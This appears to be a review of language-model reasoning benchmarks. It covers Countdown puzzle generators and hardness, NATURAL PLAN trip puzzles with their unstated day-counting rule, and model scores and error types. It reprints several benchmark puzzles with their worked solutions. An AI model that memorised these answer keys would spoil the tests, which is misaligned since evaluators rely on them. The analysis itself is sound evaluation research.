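They want a test that has a short description in ordinary language, exact rules, and answers a program can check. It should also be computationally hard to solve and have too many instances for memorization to help. Countdown does well on most of these points. Its rules fit in two sentences, every move has exactly one result, and Alliot counts 1.6 billion sets of six numbers between 1 and 100, not counting the choice of target.

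It is less clear whether the puzzles are hard, because the general game can be hard even if a particular generator produces mostly easy puzzles.

### Three generators

The three generators that Katz and colleagues compare all guarantee a solution, but they choose the target differently.

A backward generator starts from the target and undoes operations. It might split 32 into 8 × 4, then 8 into 5 + 3, then 5 into 30 − 25, which gives the opening puzzle of 25, 30, 3 and 4. A forward generator draws the numbers first, combines them with random operations and uses the result as the target. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of programs that generate puzzles for reinforcement learning and grade the answers, works this way. Katz and colleagues' generator also works forward, but it picks the rarest result as the target.

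An example with the numbers 2, 3 and 7 shows the effect of that last step. Suppose that subtraction and division always put the larger number first and that divisions must come out whole. There are then 31 paths from the three numbers to a single result, and they end at 18 different results:

| Paths that end there | Results |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2, 8 |
| 3 | 6, 12, 42 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 11, 13, 15, 17, 19, 20, 23, 27, 35 |

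The target 8 has four paths: 7 + (3 − 2), (7 − 2) + 3, (7 + 3) − 2 and (7 − 3) × 2. The first three are the same sum in a different order, but a search can find any of them. The target 19 has only one path, 7 × 3 − 2.

A generator that follows a random path is more likely to end at a target with many paths. If *c*(*t*) is the number of paths that end at target *t*, and *N* is the total number of paths, a path picked at random ends at *t* with probability *c*(*t*)/*N*. The target it produces therefore has this many paths on average:

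Σ *c*(*t*)² / *N*

Here that is 75/31, or about 2.4. The rarest-target rule always gives 1. A backward generator can't control this number, because it fixes the target before it has the final numbers, which determine what other combinations also reach the target.

A search takes longer on average when fewer paths reach the target. A program that tries the *N* possible paths in random order, without repeats, needs an average of (*N* + 1)/(*k* + 1) tries to find one of *k* solutions. That is 6.4 tries for the target 8 and 16 for the target 19.

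Rarity measures difficulty for a search without a heuristic, though, and may matter little to a player with a good one. Most people would quickly find 7 × 3 − 2 for a target of 19, because 21 is close to 19. *4OPS* (2026) instead uses the smallest number of operations that reaches the target, which makes sense when players may leave numbers unused. In that paper, simple statistics about the numbers and the target predicted whether a puzzle had a solution with about 90 percent accuracy. They predicted difficulty with only about 73 percent accuracy and consistently failed to identify the easy puzzles, so a solver is needed to tell how hard a puzzle is.

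In 2015, Alliot proposed using a solver in this way to make the television game more interesting. The producers could solve every draw in advance and keep only the puzzles that need more than four operations. Training data can instead favor puzzles whose targets are easier to hit. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) counts the solutions to each puzzle in a four-number training set of about 400,000, which deliberately underrepresents puzzles with few solutions.

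### Harder, then easier again

Countdown puzzles get much harder as the count of starting numbers rises from three to five. In *Breaking Diffusion* (2026), a left-to-right model with 6 million parameters solved 94.1 percent of three-number puzzles, 31.9 percent of four-number puzzles and 4.3 percent of five-number puzzles.

The trend does not continue at larger sizes. Katz and colleagues tested puzzles of many sizes on two solvers: ENHSP, a general planning program that can handle numbers, and search code written by a language model using a method called AutoToS, which a later section covers. For both solvers, puzzles were easy at small sizes, became hard at about eight numbers, and became easy again at about 20. This happened at roughly the same sizes with every puzzle generator they tested. Katz and colleagues say they cannot explain it.

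The change at eight numbers is probably due to computing time. ENHSP always finds a solution eventually if there is one, so when it fails on a solvable puzzle it must have run out of time or memory. By the formula in the first section, the tree has about 232 million paths with seven numbers and 26 billion with eight. Alliot's plain depth-first program took 0.74 seconds to search a seven-number draw and 61 seconds to search an eight-number one. His best program, which recognizes sets of numbers it has already explored, took 0.036 and 1.2 seconds. A faster solver or a longer time limit would therefore move the threshold.

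Lacasa and Luque offer a likely explanation for the return to easy puzzles, although they studied a slightly different game 13 years earlier. They drew *k* numbers and a target at random between 1 and *M* and computed the chance that players could reach the target using some or all of the numbers.

More numbers give more ways to miss the target but also more ways to hit it. By Nwadike and colleagues' count, there are 30,965,760 ways to order six numbers, place the brackets and choose the operations. The same formula gives only 7,680 for four numbers. The range of possible targets stays the same size, so the results crowd into it. For the simpler game with only addition and subtraction, Lacasa and Luque estimate the number of results inside the range as

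*N*(*k*) ≈ (4^*k* − *k* − 2) / (2*k* + 1)

If each of these results hits the target with a chance of 1 in *M*, the chance that at least one does is

*P* ≈ 1 − e^(−*N*(*k*)/*M*)

With *M* = 1,000, this gives about 3 percent for four numbers, 27 percent for six and 98 percent for eight. The estimate is rough, and Lacasa and Luque add a correction to match their simulations. In this estimate, the chance rises from almost 0 to almost 1 within a few steps because *N*(*k*) roughly quadruples with each extra number.

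In their simulations with all four operations, the halfway point for targets up to *M* is about 0.84 × ln *M* + 0.39 numbers, or 6.2 numbers for targets up to 1,000. Making the range ten times larger raises it by only about two numbers.

Lacasa and Luque connect this to a pattern known from other constraint satisfaction problems. A program quickly establishes that a puzzle has no solution well below the threshold, and quickly finds one of many solutions well above it. Near the threshold, it may have to search the whole tree to find the only solution. The television game, with six numbers and targets up to 999, sits close to the threshold, and they suggest this makes it hard but usually solvable.

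Alliot's complete solution of the television game supports the general picture. With six numbers, 91.2 percent of combinations of draw and target have an exact solution. That is well above the 50 percent that the formula predicts at about six numbers, probably because the television numbers are small compared with the target, whereas Lacasa and Luque drew numbers and targets from the same range. With seven numbers, every target can be reached from at least 98.5 percent of draws, and Alliot calls the game "too easy". Changing the targets to between 1,000 and 6,000 makes the seven-number game about as hard as the six-number one.

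The explanation needs some adjustment for Katz and colleagues' puzzles, which always have a solution and require the player to use every number. Their small puzzles are easy because the search tree is small, not because a program can quickly rule them out. In large puzzles, the player has to use up the extra numbers, but this is often simple. If the opening puzzle also included a 7 and an 8, the player could compute 8 − 7 = 1 and multiply the original result, 32, by 1. With 20 numbers, there are usually many ways to do this. This explanation fits the second threshold, but Katz and colleagues did not test it.

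All this makes it risky to read steady accuracy on larger puzzles as evidence that a model has learned a general method. Suppose a share *p* of the paths reach the target and a player makes *m* random guesses. The chance of success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*

The number of paths does not appear in this formula. If the tree and the number of solutions both grow 60-fold, random guessing succeeds just as often on the larger puzzles. A related effect may explain why o3-mini did better with seven numbers than with five in Herr and colleagues' tests, which used targets from 10 to 100. For numbers and targets up to 100, Lacasa and Luque's formula puts the halfway point at about four numbers. A test of generalization should therefore report, at each size, how often a random player or a simple solver succeeds with the same number of attempts.

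Katz and colleagues avoided the problem by testing language models only on four to ten numbers. This range includes the change from easy to hard but ends well below the sizes at which the puzzles become easy again.

### Is Countdown really NP-complete?

Katz and colleagues also argue that Countdown is hard in a formal sense, because it is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed answer can be checked quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the puzzle. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it quickly. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP, and nobody has found one.

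The usual proof translates a problem already known to be NP-complete into the new one, so that the new puzzle has a solution exactly when the old problem does. In the first version of their paper, Katz and colleagues start from the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. They turn each number *x* into e^*x*, where e is about 2.718, and set the target to 1. Multiplying powers adds their exponents and dividing subtracts them, so an equal split gives a solution. For example, 3, 5 and 8 split into 3 + 5 and 8, and e³ × e⁵ ÷ e⁸ = 1.

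This proof fails for three reasons. The simplest is that Countdown uses whole numbers, and these powers of e are not whole numbers.

Using 2^*x* instead would fix that, but the new puzzle would take exponentially more space to write out than the old one, so the translation would not be quick. For example, 1,000,000 has seven digits, while 2^1,000,000 has 301,030. Using only small numbers would not help either, because the partition problem is easy when the numbers are small.

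The translation also gives wrong answers, because players can add as well as multiply. The list 10, 9, 8, 2, 1 adds up to 30, and no group of these numbers adds up to 15, so no equal split exists. But the corresponding powers of 2 are 1,024, 512, 256, 4 and 2, and they do make 1:

- 1,024 + 512 = 1,536
- 4 + 2 = 6
- 1,536 ÷ 6 = 256
- 256 ÷ 256 = 1

The same steps work with powers of e.

The paper's April 2026 revision and its listing at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, still describe the game as NP-complete, and Nwadike and colleagues cite the paper for this claim in October 2026. The claim is true, but the proof comes from *Arithmetic Expression Construction* (Alcock, Asif and colleagues, 2020), which covers exactly this game, with whole numbers, all four operations and every number used once.

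They start from a version of the partition problem in which the two groups must have the same size and the same product. Take 2, 3, 4 and 6, which split into 2 × 6 and 3 × 4, both equal to 12. The translation multiplies each number by some *x* and adds two special numbers, *y* − 12*x*² and *z* − 12*x*². The target is *y* × *z*. With *x* = 10, *y* = 10,000 and *z* = 1,000,000, the puzzle has the numbers 20, 30, 40, 60, 8,800 and 998,800 and a target of 10 billion. The solution follows the split:

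- 20 × 60 = 1,200, and 1,200 + 8,800 = 10,000
- 30 × 40 = 1,200, and 1,200 + 998,800 = 1,000,000
- 10,000 × 1,000,000 = 10,000,000,000

Most of the proof shows that there is no other way to reach the target. This requires *x*, *y* and *z* to be much larger than in this example, so that no other combination produces the target by accident. The powers of e lack this safeguard. The numbers still take only a manageable number of digits to write.

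Alcock and colleagues prove that the game is "weakly" NP-complete, which means the proof relies on very large numbers. The result applies to puzzles that grow without limit in both the count and the length of their numbers. It has no bearing on puzzles with four two-digit numbers, where 1,152 paths cover every possibility. For puzzles of the size that researchers give to language models, the generator and the number of solutions are much better guides to difficulty.

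### Website puzzles and fresh puzzles

Katz and colleagues tested three language models from 2024: Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3. Each model answered directly, with reasoning text, and with Tree of Thoughts, the method in which a program runs a search using the model's suggestions and ratings. The models played the 100 Game of 24 puzzles from 4nums.com that Yao and colleagues had used, and fresh four-number puzzles from the new generator. The table shows the share of puzzles that each model solved at least once in five tries:

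| Model | Direct, website | Direct, fresh | Reasoning text, website | Reasoning text, fresh | Tree search, website | Tree search, fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 6% | 2% | 8% | 2% | 83% | 28% |
| Llama 3 | 7% | 2% | 32% | 7% | 90% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38% | 5% | 48% | 13% | 77% | 20% |

Every score is lower on the fresh puzzles. With five tries, tree search solved roughly two to four times as many website puzzles as fresh ones. On an average single try, it solved roughly four to seven times as many (47, 48 and 28 percent of the website puzzles, compared with 9, 12 and 4 percent of the fresh ones).

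Katz and colleagues suspect contamination, because the website's puzzles have been online for years. The most suggestive evidence comes from the direct answers, which leave a model little room to search. DeepSeek solved 38 percent of the website puzzles this way, while the other two models solved 6 and 7 percent. On the fresh puzzles, DeepSeek's lead shrank to three percentage points. If it were better at finding good combinations without searching, it should have kept more of that lead.

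But the fresh puzzles are also harder, because the generator chooses rare targets, which have fewer solutions. We would therefore expect a lower score on them even from a model that had never seen either set. Every website puzzle also has the same target, 24, which has many factors, so a model can learn to look for 3 × 8, 4 × 6 or 2 × 12. A fresh puzzle can have a target with no useful factors. The comparison cannot separate these effects from contamination.

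Generating new Game of 24 puzzles would not settle the question either, because only 1,820 sets of four numbers from 1 to 13 exist, and the website already lists the 1,362 that can make 24. A better test would keep the website's sets of numbers and give each a new target with as many solutions as 24 had. If scores still fell sharply, the cause would have to be familiarity with either those particular puzzles or the number 24.

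All three methods scored below 10 percent on puzzles with more than four numbers. This result depends on the method as well as on the models and the puzzles. In Herr and colleagues' tests with ordinary targets, GPT-4o also scored below 10 percent on five-number puzzles when it used Tree of Thoughts, but it solved about half or more of them when it used searches that could return to abandoned branches.

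### What the models got wrong

Katz and colleagues sorted the mistakes into seven categories, and a single step can fall into several of them. The wrong answers here are invented examples for the opening puzzle, where 25, 30, 3 and 4 must make 32:

- **Wrong format:** the answer does not follow the layout in the prompt.
- **Too few steps:** the solution stops after 30 − 25 = 5 and 5 × 3 = 15.
- **Too many steps:** the solution has four operations, although four numbers always take three.
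- **Unused numbers:** 25 + 3 + 4 = 32 leaves out the 30.
- **Wrong result:** 30 − 25 = 5, 5 × 3 = 15 and 15 + 4 = 19 obeys the rules but misses the target.
- **Wrong operator:** the solution uses something like a square root.
- **Unknown number:** 30 − 25 = 5, 5 × 3 = 15 and 15 + 30 = 45 uses the 30 a second time.

Wrong formats, unknown numbers and wrong results made up most of the errors. In tree search, unknown numbers and wrong results together accounted for 67.7 percent of DeepSeek's errors, 94.1 percent of Llama's and 95 percent of Qwen's. Wrong operators were the rarest mistake and never appeared in tree search. Unused numbers occurred mostly in direct answers.

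Only some of these mistakes are failures of planning. Reaching 19 instead of 32 with legal moves is one, but using a number that is no longer available, or that never existed, is a failure to track which numbers are left. A program that listed the legal moves, as Herr and colleagues' does, would prevent these tracking errors and show more clearly how well the model chooses between moves.

Reasoning models seem to make fewer of these mistakes. In the Game of 24 tests in *A Fragile Number Sense* (September 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and DeepSeek R1 broke the rules less often and made fewer arithmetic errors than the earlier models. Of the three, Gemini broke the rules least often and DeepSeek most often. On the harder puzzles, however, all three sometimes reasoned endlessly, and arithmetic errors seemed to become more common as the text grew longer.

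Those puzzles all have a target of 24. Herr and colleagues gave o3-mini, another reasoning model, Countdown puzzles with five and seven numbers and varying targets, but they drew the targets at random instead of choosing rare ones, and a program listed the moves and did the arithmetic. In *REASONING GYM*, which covers many kinds of puzzle, reasoning models such as o3-mini did well on most of the easy settings, but their scores dropped quickly on the hard ones. The scores on Katz and colleagues' rare-target puzzles cover only models from 2024, none of them trained to write long reasoning text, so they are a poor guide to how models of late 2026 would score.

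## Trip planning in the NATURAL PLAN test

The best-known set of trip puzzles leaves one rule out of the puzzle text. That omission probably explains why two strong models scored 98 and 5 percent on these puzzles despite scoring nearly the same on a related task. Otherwise, trip puzzles look almost as easy to grade as Countdown, because the cities, stays and flights are all fixed.

The puzzles come from NATURAL PLAN, which Google DeepMind released in 2024. It contains 1,600 trips, 1,000 meeting plans and 1,000 calendar puzzles, all in ordinary English. In a meeting plan, the player travels around San Francisco to see as many friends as possible, each available only at a certain place and time. In a calendar puzzle, the player finds a time when everyone is free. Zheng and colleagues wanted to test planning separately from tool use, so they looked up the flights and driving times and put them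 in the prompt.

### How a trip puzzle is made

The generator picks three to ten of Europe's 48 most visited cities, a total trip length and a stay of two to seven days in each city. It then adds dated appointments, such as meeting a friend in Paris from day 3 to day 5. The traveler may take only the direct flights listed in the prompt. An entry like "London and Bucharest" covers both directions, while "from Reykjavik to Stuttgart" covers only one. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reports 200 puzzles for each number of cities.

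The standard prompt puts five solved trips before the new one. These examples show the model how to format its answer so the scoring program can read it, and how to count days, which the puzzle text doesn't explain.

A plan passes only if it matches the one stored answer. *Roles with Rails* (2026) gives a formula for this check, which compares the cities and stay lengths in order. The formula ignores anything after the last stored city, so a plan with an extra city at the end would pass. A plan with every city in the right order but one stay a day too long fails.

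### Two trips solved by hand

One puzzle in Zheng and colleagues' paper is to plan a 14-day trip with five days in Helsinki, five in Barcelona and six in Florence, including a meeting with a friend in Florence between day 9 and day 14. Direct flights connect Helsinki with Barcelona and Barcelona with Florence.

The stays add up to 16 days, which fit into 14 because each flight day counts for both cities. For stays of *s*₁ to *s*ₙ days, the trip therefore ends on day

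(*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) − (*n* − 1)

which is 16 − 2 = 14 here. Three cities allow six orders. Barcelona has to be in the middle because it is the only city with flights to both of the others, and this leaves two orders. Starting in Florence would put the traveler there on days 1 to 6, too early for the friend. The answer is Helsinki on days 1 to 5, Barcelona on days 5 to 9 and Florence on days 9 to 14. Neither the flights nor the date would be enough alone, since the date by itself also allows Barcelona, Helsinki, Florence.

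Ten cities allow 3,628,800 orders, but a large puzzle can still be easy to solve by hand. Gundawar and colleagues print one with 25 days and these stays:

- Dubrovnik 4 (days 1 to 4), Berlin 4 (days 12 to 15) and Vilnius 5 (days 15 to 19)
- Stuttgart 5, Oslo 4, Manchester 3, Florence 3, Prague 2, Nice 2 and Reykjavik 2

The flight list settles the rest of the order:

1. Florence has flights only to and from Prague, so it must come first or last. Dubrovnik is first, so Florence is last and Prague comes just before it.
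2. Vilnius has flights only to and from Berlin and Oslo. Berlin comes before it, so Oslo comes after it, on days 19 to 22. Prague and Florence then fill the days up to 25.
3. Manchester, Nice, Reykjavik and Stuttgart have to fit between days 4 and 12. Dubrovnik has flights only to and from Manchester and Oslo, so Manchester is next.
4. From Stuttgart, the traveler can fly only to Manchester or Berlin, so Stuttgart comes just before Berlin. Of the two cities left, only Reykjavik has a flight to Stuttgart, which puts Nice before Reykjavik.

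The full route is Dubrovnik, Manchester, Nice, Reykjavik, Stuttgart, Berlin, Vilnius, Oslo, Prague and Florence. Careful bookkeeping is enough to solve this puzzle, without guessing or backtracking. Others in the set may need some search.

Even then, the search is small for an ordinary program. The day the traveler finishes a group of cities depends on which cities are in the group, not on their order, so the program only has to track which cities the traveler has visited and which one they are in. With ten cities, that makes 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 combinations.

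GPT-4o-mini's answer to the ten-city puzzle started with a nonexistent flight from Dubrovnik to Stuttgart and ended on day 32. It also counted days inconsistently. It counted days 4 to 8 in Stuttgart as five days, which matches the stored answers, but days 22 to 24 in Nice as two days instead of three.

### Scores in 2024

Zheng and colleagues tested five models, all of them now several generations old:

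| Model | Trips | Meetings | Calendars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7.3% | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 31.1% | 47.0% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.7% | 45.2% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 25.6% | 23.9% | 34.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.8% | 39.1% | 48.9% |

Scores fell steeply as trips included more cities, and every model solved less than 5 percent of the problems with ten cities. GPT-4o did about as well as GPT-4 Turbo on meeting planning and calendar scheduling but was unusually weak at trip planning, solving hardly any of the problems.

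Zheng and colleagues looked at ten of GPT-4o's failed trips to find out why they failed. Seven used flights that don't exist and three got the dates wrong. On the Helsinki puzzle, GPT-4o started in Barcelona, went to Helsinki and then flew to Florence, although there is no such flight. Starting in Barcelona was a planning mistake. It is a legal first step, but it makes the trip impossible, as looking one flight further ahead would show.

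NATURAL PLAN gives an example of a different dating mistake. The trip lasts eight days, with four in Berlin, three in Munich and three in Dubrovnik. GPT-4o put the cities in the right order but gave Munich days 4 to 7 and Dubrovnik days 7 to 10, so the plan ran two days over. It had counted each flight day only for the city the traveler was leaving, even though the five examples in its prompt counted flight days for both cities.

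Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 2.7 percent of trips with one example in the prompt, 34.8 percent with five, and 39.9 percent with 800, which took up 355,000 tokens. The one-example score may be so low because a single trip isn't enough to show that the flight day always counts toward both cities. The 800-example score isn't strictly comparable with the others, because that test used only a fifth of the puzzles and drew its examples from the rest. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash did best with 20 examples and got worse with more.

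Zheng and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the five examples. Examples with two fewer cities than the test puzzle generally worked better than examples with two more, although GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash did better with the harder examples on trips of five to eight cities.

Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tested Gemma 2, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on the same trips using either Tree of Thoughts, Monte Carlo tree search or a debate among several copies of the model. All three methods brought Gemma close to the larger models when the prompt had few examples. Beyond four examples, the larger models did better without any search. Debate did about as well as tree search, although it doesn't explore a tree. Making the model consider several plans seems to have helped, and the search itself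 may have added little.

### Checking the plan

Zheng and colleagues then asked the models to check their own plans and fix any mistakes. Scores dropped for every model, and they dropped more for GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro than for the weaker GPT-3.5. The researchers suggest that the stronger models were overconfident about correcting themselves.

The paper's printed example suggests another cause. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro each reviewed what appears to be the correct Helsinki plan, and both treated the shared flight days as errors. GPT-4 Turbo wrote that the stays added up to more than 14 days (it gave a total of 15, but the total is 16) and cut one day each from Helsinki and Florence. Gemini wrote that the plan used day 5 twice, and its new plan visits Barcelona twice. The prompt for this step contained no solved examples and did not state the rule that a flight day counts toward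 both cities. A stronger model is more likely to add up the days and find the conflict, which would explain why the stronger models lost more.

Gundawar and colleagues used a program instead of the model to judge each plan. The program first confirms that it can read the plan, then checks the length of each stay, the flights and the appointments. If it finds a mistake, it sends the model a description and prompts it for a new plan, for up to ten rounds in all.

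| Model | Trips, one answer | Trips, with checker | Ten-city trips, one answer | Ten-city trips, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.2% | 12.1% | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 40.0% | 0 of 200 | 6 of 200 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.4% | 47.0% | 8 of 200 | 15 of 200 |

GPT-4o gained by far the most, perhaps partly because the checker's messages reveal the missing rule. For the ten-city trip above, the message was "Total duration of plan is 41, expected 34", although the trip lasts 25 days. A model that works out that 34 is 25 days plus nine flights has learned how the test counts. GPT-4o also made many flight mistakes that the checker could point out, so the rule probably doesn't explain all of the gain. The checker helped little on ten-city trips, where even Claude solved fewer than one in ten.

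### Why one model scored 98 percent and another 5

La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues tested much newer models on NATURAL PLAN in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), and their 2026 revision includes OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini-3-flash. They used 50 puzzles of each kind, averaged the results over three runs, and had GPT-5-mini judge whether each plan matched the stored answer.

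| Model | Calendars | Meetings | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 24% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.9% | 85.3% | 5.3% |
| Gemini-3-flash | 93.0% | 84.4% | 98.4% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash are almost level on meetings and 93 points apart on trips. (An average of 98.4 percent isn't possible with three runs of 50 puzzles, so the description of the runs can't be quite right for Gemini. This makes no difference to a gap of that size.)

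La Malfa and colleagues were surprised by the low trip scores and read through the plans. They found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count a travel day only for the city the traveler is leaving, as GPT-4o had done with Munich. On the Helsinki puzzle, that would mean Helsinki on days 1 to 5, Barcelona on days 6 to 10 and Florence on days 11 to 16, two days more than the trip allows. They also criticize the stored answers for counting a travel day in full for both cities, which they consider unrealistic when the journey is long.

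They name only GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, and don't say how many of the failures come from the day count. GPT-5.4 probably has the same habit. This is an inference, but a fairly strong one for two reasons.

GPT-5.4 scores much higher than GPT-5-mini on meeting planning, 85 percent against 24, but barely higher on trip planning. If the trips were hard because they need more planning, the stronger model should have done much better there too. If both models misread a rule, they would both score near zero on trips.

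The second comes from the paper's main experiment, in which the models translated each puzzle into a formal description for a planning program to solve. A later section covers this approach. With GPT-5.4 as translator, the system solved every problem in three of four sets of classical planning problems and 81.3 percent of the meeting puzzles, but only 3.3 percent of the trips. Since the planning program did the searching, the trip failures most likely came from GPT-5.4's descriptions, and a wrong day count would make every description wrong.

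Whether the prompts contained solved examples also matters, because only the examples show the rule in use. La Malfa and colleagues don't mention examples, saying only that the model receives the prompt in natural language. According to *Object Aligner* (2026), the released data include a prompt without examples for every trip. If La Malfa and colleagues used those prompts, the GPT-5 models had to guess how to count the days, and their scores aren't comparable with the five-example scores from 2024.

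Gemini-3-flash evidently used the same counting rule as the stored answers. It may have worked out the rule from the numbers, or it may have seen the puzzles in training, since the trips and their stored answers are on GitHub. However, the meeting puzzles are also public, and Gemini had no advantage on those.

The judge can't explain the gap between 98 and 5 percent. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, and the highest and lowest scores differed by 2 points on trips and by 12 points on meetings, which is six puzzles out of 50. That makes the judge too unreliable to rank GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash on meetings, where they are one point apart. La Malfa and colleagues suggest asking for answers in a fixed format so that a program can grade them.

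### Stating the rule

The simplest remedy is to add the rule to the puzzle. The trip prompts printed in *SETS* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) include the rule that the traveler can fly on the last day of a visit and arrive the same day, and that both the arrival day and the departure day count toward the stay. They also keep the five examples.

Stating the rule seems to make little difference when a model already sees five examples. Given the rule and five examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 41.6 percent of these trips in one attempt, compared with 39.4 percent when Gundawar and colleagues gave it five examples without the rule. The answer formats differed, and the versions of Claude may have too. Nobody in these studies ran GPT-5.4 on trips with the rule stated, which would most directly test the explanation above.

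The rule may matter more when a model checks its own work. Chen and colleagues asked each model to list the constraints, test the plan against each one and write a new plan if it found a mistake. This prompt included solved examples as well as the rule. Self-correction, which had lowered every score in 2024, now raised every score:

| Model | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
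| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.6% | 46.1% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.4% | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.1% | 87.4% | 90.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with reasoning | 37.3% | 46.7% | 49.4% |

Chen and colleagues attribute such gains to better models. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost points in the earlier study and gained 11 in theirs. They used a later version, but the clearer prompt is probably part of the reason. When Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected one of its own trips, it was right 97.5 percent of the time.

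Models still made mistakes even when the prompt included the rule. In one printed check, a model confirmed that a correct plan met every constraint, including three days in Amsterdam on days 2 to 4, but then rejected the plan because of the Amsterdam days. In another, a model approved a flight from Santorini to Stockholm when the list had only the flight from Stockholm to Santorini.

The table's last row also includes failures unrelated to planning, because the Gemini 2.5 models sometimes wrote answers in a format the scoring program couldn't read. Flash-Lite solved 37.3 percent of trips with its first answer, but 80 percent when it had a budget of a million tokens and Chen and colleagues took its most common readable answer. Some of that gain comes from voting, and some from ignoring unreadable answers.

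Voting among a model's sampled answers suits trip planning better than Countdown. Qin and colleagues found that a Countdown puzzle's several correct answers split the vote, while a trip-planning problem is supposed to have only one.

### Trips with more than one answer

Exact-match scoring depends on each problem having only one solution. Zheng and colleagues say this is the case, and Bohnet and colleagues repeat the claim. The ten-city trip above does have only one solution.

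The promise of a single correct answer does not hold for the calendar puzzles. In an example from Zheng and colleagues' paper, Harold is free all day, and the task is to find half an hour when he and Patrick can meet. The stored answer is 9:30 to 10:00, but Patrick is also free at 10:00, 12:00, 13:30, 14:30 and 16:30, and the puzzle does not require the earliest time. Gundawar and colleagues found such cases and changed the calendar scoring to accept every valid time, but they did not change the scoring for trips.

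Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, report the same problem with trips. Many plans satisfied all the constraints but differed from the stored answer, so the researchers scored each plan by the share of constraints it met. One of the reasoning texts they print includes the question of whether two cities can share a flight day.

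One likely source of extra answers is the wording of the appointments. In the printed trips, an appointment's dates always cover the whole stay, so "a wedding in Athens between day 5 and day 10" means that the traveler is in Athens from day 5 to day 10. In ordinary English, it means a wedding on some day in that period. Chen and colleagues print this example as part of a 16-day trip with five days in Paris, six in Athens, two in Stockholm and six in Santorini, and a friend to meet in Paris between day 1 and day 5. If the dates must cover the whole stay, only the route Paris, Athens, Stockholm, Santorini works. On the ordinary reading, Paris, Stockholm, Athens, Santorini also works, because it puts the traveler in Athens from day 6 to day 11, but the exact-match program would mark it wrong.

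Scoring the share of constraints met avoids this problem but makes weak plans look good. GPT-4o met 55.7 percent of the constraints in Zhang and colleagues' test, while in 2024 it got 3.7 percent of whole trips right. The prompts were different, but most of the gap comes from the scoring. *Roles with Rails* uses another form of partial credit, the share of days on which the plan and the stored answer put the traveler in the same city. This still assumes that the stored answer is the only correct one. If the prompt includes the rules, a checker that accepts any plan obeying all of them would be better than either method.

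### Planning or constraint satisfaction?

Zheng and colleagues present all three tasks as planning. La Malfa and colleagues consider them closer to constraint satisfaction problems. Gundawar and colleagues call them scheduling problems, and treat scheduling as a special kind of planning.

For trips, as for Countdown, the difference between planning and constraint satisfaction is mostly one of description, because the number of steps is known in advance. Classical planning can be much harder because the number of steps is not known, and even the shortest plan may be too long to write out. Gundawar and colleagues note that this puts classical planning in a harder class (PSPACE-complete) than constraint satisfaction (generally NP-complete).

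La Malfa and colleagues' NATURAL PLAN results don't support their broader conclusion that language models succeed at standard planning tasks but fail at constraint satisfaction. Calendar puzzles are also constraint satisfaction problems, and all three models in the table scored above 80 percent on them. Gemini-3-flash solved nearly all the trips. Scores drop sharply where a model seems to have misread the day count, a problem specific to the trip puzzles.

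Trips still require some lookahead, as GPT-4o's Barcelona mistake shows. How much they require is unclear, because Zheng and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of cities, and even a ten-city trip can be solved by a series of forced steps. A better measure would be how many wrong choices a simple solver makes before it finds the answer.

### Should the model have to work out the rule?

A model should arguably be able to infer that a travel day counts toward both cities, even when the prompt doesn't say so. If each travel day counts only once, the stays in the Helsinki trip add up to 16 days, but the trip lasts 14, so no order of the cities works. The same is true of every trip in the set, because the stays always exceed the trip length by one day per flight. A careful solver would notice this pattern and infer the rule. People planning real trips often have to fill in unstated rules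 like this one, and a model that can't will be less useful.

Working out how the test counts days is a different skill from planning, and the test mixes the two, which makes the scores hard to interpret. All 1,600 trips use the same unstated counting rule, so a model that misreads it once will probably misread it every time. A model that planned perfectly but counted the other way would score about zero. GPT-5.4's score of 5.3 percent may therefore reflect one mistake repeated on nearly every trip, in which case it gives almost no information about how well GPT-5.4 orders cities.

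Counting a flight day in full for both cities is also a debatable response. If someone asks for 16 days of visits in a 14-day trip, pointing out the conflict is arguably more helpful, but exact-match scoring gives no credit for it.

Running the test with and without the rule would separate the two skills. The score with the rule would measure planning, and the drop without it would measure how often the model misinterprets the puzzle.

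## Trips with budgets, hotels and search tools: TravelPlanner and its successors

In *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the model has to find the facts it needs, whereas a NATURAL PLAN prompt contains them all. The model gets a request in ordinary English, such as a five-day trip for two from Syracuse to two cities in Georgia on about $2,000. It then uses search tools to choose the cities, transportation, lodging, restaurants and attractions. Researchers call a language model that works like this, taking many steps and seeing the result of each one, an agent.

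The tools search a fixed database of nearly four million records, most of them flights in March 2022. Xie and colleagues took the records from public sources and changed many of them. For example, they assigned restaurants and rental homes to cities at random, so a "Brooklyn Home" can be in Atlanta. A model therefore can't plan these trips from memory, which guards against contamination.

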